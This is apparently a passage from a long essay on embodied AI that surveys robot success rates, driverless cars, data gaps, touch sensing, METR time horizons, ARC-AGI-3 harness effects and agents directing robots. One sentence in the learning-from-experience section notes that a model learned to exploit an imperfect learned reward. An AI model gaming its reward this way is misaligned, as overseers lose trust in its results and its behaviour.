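A towel-folding robot handles similar towels on a similar table all day. Success rates fall quickly when the work varies more. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans, and an average of about 52% on a set of difficult tasks that included turning a key in a lock. Robots were also typically three to ten times slower than people, but Rivière and Denain considered speed a lesser obstacle because a household robot can work while its owner is out. They considered the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks the main bottleneck, and wrote that developers rarely demonstrated it. The autumn results provide some of the missing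 demonstrations, but with success rates too low for warehouse use.

Some companies have planned around this weakness. Galbot's chief strategy officer, Zhao Yuli, said in May 2026 that the company had deployed more than 1,000 robots in Chinese shops, warehouses and pharmacy chains. Wood's *Embodied AI steps out of the lab but scaling challenges remain* reports Zhao's view that robots do well in familiar or partly organised places and struggle elsewhere, so Galbot is starting with the former. A pharmacy can give every medicine a fixed shelf, but a family can't run its home that way, and a robot that needs retraining to handle new saucepans isn't much help there.

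### Driverless cars

No company sells the level-5 car that LeCun used as a test of machine intelligence. The driverless taxis on the road are level 4, which means they need no human driver but stay within a defined area. Waymo, the best-known operator, began as a Google project in 2009 and took 11 years to open a fully driverless service to the public, in Phoenix in 2020.

Within their areas, these cars seem to drive well. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities, and found that the driverless cars had about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Waymo was studying its own cars, and such crashes are so rare that the exact percentage is uncertain, but the study draws on far more experience than any household robot has.

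Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills no more often than American drivers do. Smaller projects have driven far less. According to Wood, the Singaporean company Grab covered 40,000 kilometres in its driverless pilot, less than a ten-thousandth of that distance. In 2026 Nvidia released Alpamayo 2 Super, a 32-billion-weight driving model that writes out reasons for its decisions, but The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei* notes that the company gave no reliable comparison with Waymo or Tesla.

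Unusual conditions still cause trouble for self-driving cars. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo explained that its software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes sends remote staff a request for confirmation. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up. An ordinary driver would probably have managed to get through, even without having experienced a citywide power cut before.

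Driverless cars therefore support LeCun on one point. Machines can become very good at a physical task in a familiar area and still handle rare situations worse than a person with much less practice. Driverless cars don't support the stronger conclusion that machines can't drive, and they are an imperfect guide to robots with hands. Rivière and Denain argue that moving around is more forgiving than handling objects, because a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room but not when it grasps a glass. This suggests that household robots will take longer than cars did. But a household robot can stop and wait whenever it is unsure, which a car on a motorway can't safely do, and mistakes in a task like folding towels don't injure anyone. A company can therefore sell a towel-folding robot long before it is as reliable as a driverless car must be.

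### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, expects slow progress because robots have too little data to learn from. In *Science Robotics* in August 2025, he described a "100,000-year data gap" between robots and language models. The figure is his estimate of how long a person would take to read all the text used to train a large language model.

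The estimate is easy to reproduce. DeepSeek's base model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. A person reading 240 words per minute, day and night, would need about 88,000 years to read them all.

Recordings of people amount to far less. The 2.2 million hours of human data behind Liber-0 equal about 250 years, and Nvidia's 23,500 hours of teleoperation equal less than three. Figure is growing its collection much faster. More than 90,000 people contribute each week, Fox reports, and together they add about 35 minutes of recordings every second. That is about 2,100 years of recordings per year, so Figure would need almost half a century to collect 100,000 years' worth.

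But an hour of reading and an hour of video are not the same amount of data. An hour of reading at 240 words per minute supplies about 19,000 tokens. Suppose a robot model takes in 15 video frames per second and turns each into 256 tokens. An hour of video then supplies

15 × 3,600 × 256 = 13.8 million tokens,

about 700 times as many. A million hours would supply 13.8 trillion, nearly as many as DeepSeek used. In tokens, the gap has almost closed.

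That count is also misleading, because successive frames of a video are nearly identical, and a person who packs boxes all day records the same few movements thousands of times. Neither years nor tokens measure how much a robot can learn from a recording, so we can't use Goldberg's figure to judge how far robots are from having enough data.

Experiments that compare kinds of training data are more useful. LiberAI trained models on one kind of human data at a time and then gave each the same robot training. The model trained on 10,000 hours of glove recordings did better than the one trained on 2 million hours of web video, 200 times as many hours. LiberAI makes the glove, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment.

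Variety in training data also matters. Physical Intelligence trained its 2025 model π0.5 with and without recordings from robots in many other homes. In unfamiliar conditions, the version trained with these recordings followed instructions 94% of the time, and the version trained without them did so only 33% of the time. A thousand hours of recordings may therefore be much more useful if they come from a hundred homes instead of one.

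Human video seems to improve results on real robots. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026) describes a test on 72 tasks in which Nvidia increased the share of its human video used in training from none to all. Scores on the physical robot rose from 50% to 70%. That is a substantial gain from roughly 400,000 hours of video, but it doesn't show how much another 400,000 would add. If each further 20-point gain took ten times as much video, Nvidia would need 4 million hours to reach 90%.

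Goldberg doubts that ordinary video will close the data gap, because it is hard to recover exact three-dimensional movements from a flat picture. He wants companies to use conventional engineering to make robots good enough for paid work, then collect data while the robots do it. Waymo does this with its cars, and Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, does it with its parcel-sorting robots. Galbot's plan is much the same. Nvidia (2026) instead favored human data, which it called "the most scalable source of robot intelligence" when it released GR00T N1.7 in April 2026.

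LiberAI's results suggest that robot demonstrations and glove recordings can partly replace each other. In a test on eight tasks, a model trained on a quarter of the robot demonstrations and a full set of glove recordings scored 75.6 out of 100 for progress, compared with 72.8 for a model trained on all the robot demonstrations and no glove recordings. When the robot demonstrations covered only picking and placing, adding glove recordings of other actions raised the progress score on those actions from 2.2 to 47.5.

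### Learning touch from video

Rodney Brooks, who built the can-collecting robot Herbert, thinks companies are gathering the wrong kind of data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, he argued that a robot can't learn to use its hands well from video because video doesn't record touch. The palm and fingers of a human hand have about 17,000 touch sensors. When a glass starts to slip, these sensors let people tighten their grip before they are aware of the slip.

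Brooks pointed to an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a person takes a match out of a box and lights it. After the researchers numbed the person's fingertips, the task took about four times as long, with a lot of fumbling, although the person could see as well as before.

He also disputed the claim that enough data will solve any problem, as it did for speech and images. Engineers in those fields already knew how to record what matters to people, using microphones and cameras that capture roughly what ears and eyes receive. No comparable device records everything a hand feels, so nobody has a large collection of touch data to train a network on.

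A year later, Nvidia's robots lit matches using GR00T 2, which receives no direct touch data, so the task evidently doesn't require touch. That doesn't refute Brooks entirely, because the person with numb fingertips also lit the match eventually. Vision can replace touch, but it makes the task slower and less reliable. Teleoperation supports the same conclusion. An operator usually feels little or nothing of what the gripper holds, so anything the operator can make the robot do can be done mainly by sight.

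The failures that Nvidia's researchers acknowledge fit Brooks's argument quite well. A person can feel at once that a screw has stopped turning too early, but the screw head looks much the same on camera either way. A humanoid that had to wipe up a spill with a towel under its foot succeeded in less than half of its attempts. It had to press hard enough to wipe but gently enough not to slip, which is difficult to judge from a picture. This failure is weaker evidence than the one with the screw, because poor balance could also explain it.

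Some robots already have touch sensors. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* lists fingertip sensors and palm cameras among the inputs to the network that controls Figure 03, and Fox reports that the fingertips can detect a force of three grams. Brooks's objection therefore applies to the training data rather than to the robot. Head-mounted cameras don't record touch, so the robot has to learn to use touch from its own practice or from people wearing pressure-sensitive gloves. This data is slower to collect than video, but the robot may need less of it if it has already learned from video what to pick up and roughly how to reach for it.

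Video alone seems to be enough to train robots for tasks that need no touch. Figure claims in *Project Go-Big* that a humanoid learned only from human video to follow conversational instructions for moving around a home. A robot can choose a path to the fridge almost entirely from what its cameras record, but opening a jar depends on how tightly the lid is stuck, which the cameras can't show.

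## Joining reasoning, prediction and action in one agent

An agent with all of Betker's ingredients would still have to sustain his loop of planning, acting and revising for a long time. How much of the loop works today depends mainly on where the agent acts.

### Long tasks in software

Reasoning, prediction and action are easiest to combine in software. A broken program often produces an error message, so the agent can detect that its prediction was wrong, and it can restore the previous version and try again.

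METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task such agents can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on most of its tasks, over a hundred in all, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time a person needs. We can write the curve as

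P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ),

where t is the human time and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. It measures the difficulty of the task and not how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

| Model | Released or tested | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
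| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January. In March it corrected a calculation mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The last figure, added in May, is only a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR published an estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but didn't consider it robust, so the test has nearly reached the limit of what it can measure.

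A long horizon at 50% doesn't imply high reliability on shorter work. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours and k is 0.86. The curve then predicts 80% success on tasks that take a person about 3.2 hours, but 99% success only on tasks of about five minutes. (METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks.)

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes. This is good evidence that AI agents can now often notice a surprise and revise their plan in software work, at least over a few hours. But METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR found that performance drops substantially when it judges the work as a whole. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the analysis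 to areas such as computer use and self-driving, using less robust data. METR expects horizons for different kinds of paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

Even 16 hours is only two working days. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand agents could do them separately. Betker's agent has to keep making progress on a single task in which later decisions depend on earlier ones, possibly for months.

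### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests the loop in turn-based puzzle games that are new to the agent and come with no instructions. The player has to try actions to find out what they do, work out the rules and the aim, and then plan how to reach it. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed. People can solve every game, but the average person doesn't solve all of them efficiently. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

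ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. A harness is the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it gets too long.

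| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness keeps Astra's notes after each step but discards its hidden reasoning, so Astra loses any tentative or half-finished ideas it didn't write down. This may also explain why Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. Without hidden reasoning, it may have put more of its thinking into the notes.

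OpenAI had found the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, and dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on every turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its score suggested, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

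The harness also makes scores easy to misuse. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with 30.16% on the official one. This vendor result needs independent confirmation, but it suggests the effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

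Memory therefore contributes something separate from reasoning, at least in these games. Astra scored 34 points higher with memory and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort and only its notes. Better reasoning made up for some of the missing memory, but not all of it. But OpenAI could add this memory with ordinary software, without retraining the model. The memory also has to last only until the end of a game, so the result doesn't show that Astra can build up knowledge over months.

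ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, then others to handle combat, predict the guards' patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. This is very close to Betker's full loop, with a world model that the agent wrote itself.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That is impressive by Chollet's standard, although this comparison, like the earlier ARC puzzles, doesn't count practice during training. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

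### Bodies in video games

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, controls a character in three-dimensional video games. It receives the screen image and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, without access to the game's internal data. A Gemini model interprets the instruction, reasons about what to do and chooses the key presses. Google DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's performance and could follow instructions in games it had not trained on and in worlds generated by Genie 3.

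SIMA 2 can also improve through practice. One Gemini model proposes tasks in a new game, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another model scores the attempts. The developers then use this experience to train the next version of the agent, without further human demonstrations. The agent changes only when it is retrained, not while it plays.

SIMA 2 is weakest at the later steps of the loop. Google DeepMind acknowledged that the agent struggled with long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checking whether it has reached the goal. It also had a short memory, because processing a longer history would have made it too slow to play. Turn-based games like those in ARC-AGI-3 don't advance until the player acts, so keeping a longer history raises the cost of running an agent but doesn't make it too slow to play.

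### A reasoning model that directs a robot

Developers can add deliberation to a robot by having a reasoning model decide what to do next and a model trained on robot data control the movements. Nvidia combined GR00T 2 with a separate planner this way, and the robot completed 98 of 100 toy-plane assemblies. If an assembly takes ten steps, each step must have succeeded about 99.8% of the time. The combination can therefore be reliable over several steps, but the test covered only one job, and GR00T 2 alone did far worse on tasks it had not practised.

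In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested how much language models need such help, using simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. When a model had to specify each movement of the robot's hand, it completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks. Models did far better when they supervised a trained vision-language-action model, accepting or rejecting the movements it proposed, but the trained model did even better unsupervised. Older language models spoiled much of its work, while the best ones interfered less and helped on tasks it couldn't do alone.

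GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, was a better supervisor. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) compares several ways of combining it with Physical Intelligence's π0.5 on RoboDojo, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms.

| Control of the arm | Success | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | – |
| Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 carries them out | 5.8% | 0.4 |
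| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| Astra reviews π0.5's movements four at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| Astra alone, with notes from demonstrations | 29.7% | 9.6 |
| Astra reviews π0.5's movements, with notes | 54.2% | 19.3 |

Giving π0.5 a plan didn't help. Performance improved when Astra could check each group of movements before the robot made them and adjust when something went wrong. The model that controls the movements therefore has to be part of this loop of checking and adjusting, rather than just execute a finished plan. Supervision probably also helped more here than in Anthropic's test because π0.5 performed so poorly on these tasks that intervening could do little harm.

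*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by the robot company Galbot, reports a similar 48% for Astra with π0.5 on some of the RoboDojo tasks. *RoboArchitect* (2026), which automates the design of robot agents, often arrived at the same division of labour without anyone specifying it. The paper also cites a study in which coding models did better when they directed trained robot policies than when they controlled the motion themselves.

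### General-purpose agents on RoboLab-120

Some agents have nevertheless outscored trained robot models. *RoboLab*, by Yang, Dagli and colleagues, describes a simulated test of 120 tabletop tasks, such as stacking blocks in a given order or putting all the green fruit on a plate. The tasks average about two parts each. Two language-model agents led Nvidia's ranking for the test in mid-November 2026.

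| System | Kind | All tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Language-model agent | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | Language-model agent | 57.1% | 50.6% |
| Lakeside | Trained robot model | 51.0% | 42.4% |
| BiMind v0.5 | Trained robot model | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| Praxis-1 | Trained robot model, open | 46.2% | 40.0% |
| π0.5 | Trained robot model, open | 28.0% | 13.5% |

AMP1 was 40 percentage points ahead of Praxis-1 and 58 ahead of π0.5. It uses depth images as well as ordinary ones, which should help it locate objects, but the ranking doesn't include details of how it controls the arm. RoboRSI is apparently Astra, since *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* gives the same score for Astra on this test. In that framework, Astra receives camera images and the robot's state and specifies where the hand should move next, and ordinary control software works out the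 joint angles. When the researchers made Astra specify the joint angles itself on RoboDojo, its success rate fell from 15.6% to 9.7%.

Part of the agents' lead probably comes from understanding instructions better. In Yang and colleagues' examples, π0.5 could take all the bananas out of a bin when the instruction mentioned bananas, but didn't finish when the instruction was to empty the grey bin.

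Other agents control robots by writing programs. *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent 14 basic tools for moving, perceiving and tracking the robot's state, which the agent combined in short pieces of Python. On real two-armed robots, the agent succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts across nine tasks. *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (Talwar, Nijs and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough to run on a single workstation. The agent succeeded in 30 of 45 attempts on a real arm, but took between 3.4 and 67.5 minutes.

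### When the world doesn't wait

Simulators usually pause while a language model computes. On RoboDojo, the standard limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of robot movement, while Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing. In a test that allowed ten times as many movements, Astra's success rate with notes from demonstrations roughly tripled to 81.9%, mostly because it could detect failed attempts and try again.

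That method is much less useful on real hardware. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also reports tests of Astra, without demonstrations, on eight real robots. Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects, but in none of 11 attempts to insert a plug. Some of the plug attempts ended when the arm hit something and shut down. On a humanoid robot, Astra spent about 90% of the time deliberating, and a single attempt to handle an object took over an hour.

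Astra did find one useful solution on its own. A two-armed robot had to put a flower in a vase, but the vase's opening was out of view of the camera on the arm holding the stem. Astra moved the other arm until its camera showed the opening, then inserted the flower. People who operate robots remotely can usually see the scene with their own eyes, so their demonstrations rarely include this kind of movement.

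In robot tests, detecting errors was often harder than choosing actions. Astra classified a mug as hanging on a peg because the two overlapped in the camera image, but the peg had not gone through the handle. In another task, it hung up a pair of headphones, then pulled them off the stand while trying to adjust an earcup. More time can't help if the agent has already spilled liquid on the table or wrongly classified the task as complete.

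Astra also had problems in a simulated apartment that kept running while it was thinking. It opened the fridge to put the milk away, then carried fruit to the table and left the door open for almost eight minutes. It also watched an egg and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. By the time it did so, about 90 seconds later, the egg had charred. These few failures were selected, so they don't show how often such failures happen, but they do show that a correct plan can be useless if it comes too late. A test that pauses while the agent thinks would miss this.

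### Learning from experience

In April 2025, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitating human data was reaching its limits. They expected the next agents to learn mostly from their own actions, over months or years instead of short conversations. Rewards would come from results in the world, such as a patient's blood pressure or a student's exam score, rather than a person's opinion of an answer. An agent could then discover things no person had written down, as AlphaZero did in Go.

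Most objectives don't come with a reliable score. A health agent that learned only from resting heart rate might recommend something that lowered it but harmed the patient. Silver and Sutton suggest combining many signals and letting the user's feedback adjust how much each one counts. That may help, but somebody still has to notice when the agent is pursuing the wrong thing, and R1's training showed how easily a model can learn to exploit an imperfect learned reward.

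Reinforcement learning already works on some physical robots. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence described a method called Recap, which trains a network to predict how close a robot is to finishing a task. The method labels an action as good if it brings success nearer than expected, and as bad otherwise. The model that controls the robot's movements trains on both kinds of action with their labels, and the software then gives it the "good" label so that it produces good actions. People also step in to correct mistakes, and their corrections are added to the training data. The company reported that on some of its hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved failures. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours.

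Recap improves a robot at a particular job through rounds of practice and retraining. Continual learning is a more ambitious goal, in which an agent keeps learning from whatever it does without losing what it already knows. Retaining old skills is hard because a network stores many skills in the same weights. Training it to fold towels changes weights that it may also need for making coffee, and the resulting loss of skill is called catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce this by mixing old examples into the new training data, but then they have to store those examples and train on them again.

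### Notes or new weights

Hassabis named continual learning and memory separately in his April list of what AI still lacks. Whether an agent needs both depends on how much it can do with notes and a long history while its weights stay fixed.

The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a good argument against relying on notes in June 2025. He imagined teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away, and giving the next student written instructions about what went wrong. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions. He argued that people improve at their jobs much as musicians do, through many small corrections that they could never write down in full.

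The robot experiments with Astra came close to this situation. Astra studied demonstrations and wrote a package of instructions, pictures, recorded movements and small programs. Unlike Patel's student, who gets only words, an agent can also store numbers and working code. Every attempt started in a fresh session with the same package and the same weights. On four humanoid tasks, the package raised the success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) describes another system, RoboICL, that combines demonstrations with a lasting record of the robot's own interactions.

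But Astra's notes were mostly useful for the tasks they came from. One group of RoboDojo tasks had no demonstrations, so Astra had to use notes from the other groups, and it did worse there than in any of them. A person, by contrast, usually finds it easier to hang up a coat after learning to hang up mugs. The notes also came from successful demonstrations and stayed fixed during the test, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent can write equally good notes from its own mistakes.

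Storage is another limit. If a model can process a million tokens at once, it can hold almost four years of an agent's written conclusions, at one 700-token page a day, but less than four and a half minutes of video at the rate assumed earlier for robot models. The agent therefore has to rely on its notes for anything it observed earlier than that, and it has to decide what to write down before it knows what will matter.

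This suggests that notes can replace continual learning better for facts and plans than for skills. The household robot in Betker's loop needs only a one-line note to remember that the tomato plant's soil stays wet for days. How to pour water without splashing is harder to write down, and retraining on the robot's own attempts, as Recap does, seems more promising. ARC-AGI-3 demonstrated that some kind of memory is necessary, but nobody has shown that the weights must change continuously. Occasional retraining, with notes in between, might be enough.

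*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* proposes a test that could help settle this. An agent would spend a long period in an unfamiliar home, retain what it learned from one request to the next, and be scored on how quickly it became competent. Researchers could run one copy that relied on notes alone and another that also retrained on its own experience, then compare how they handled requests new to both.
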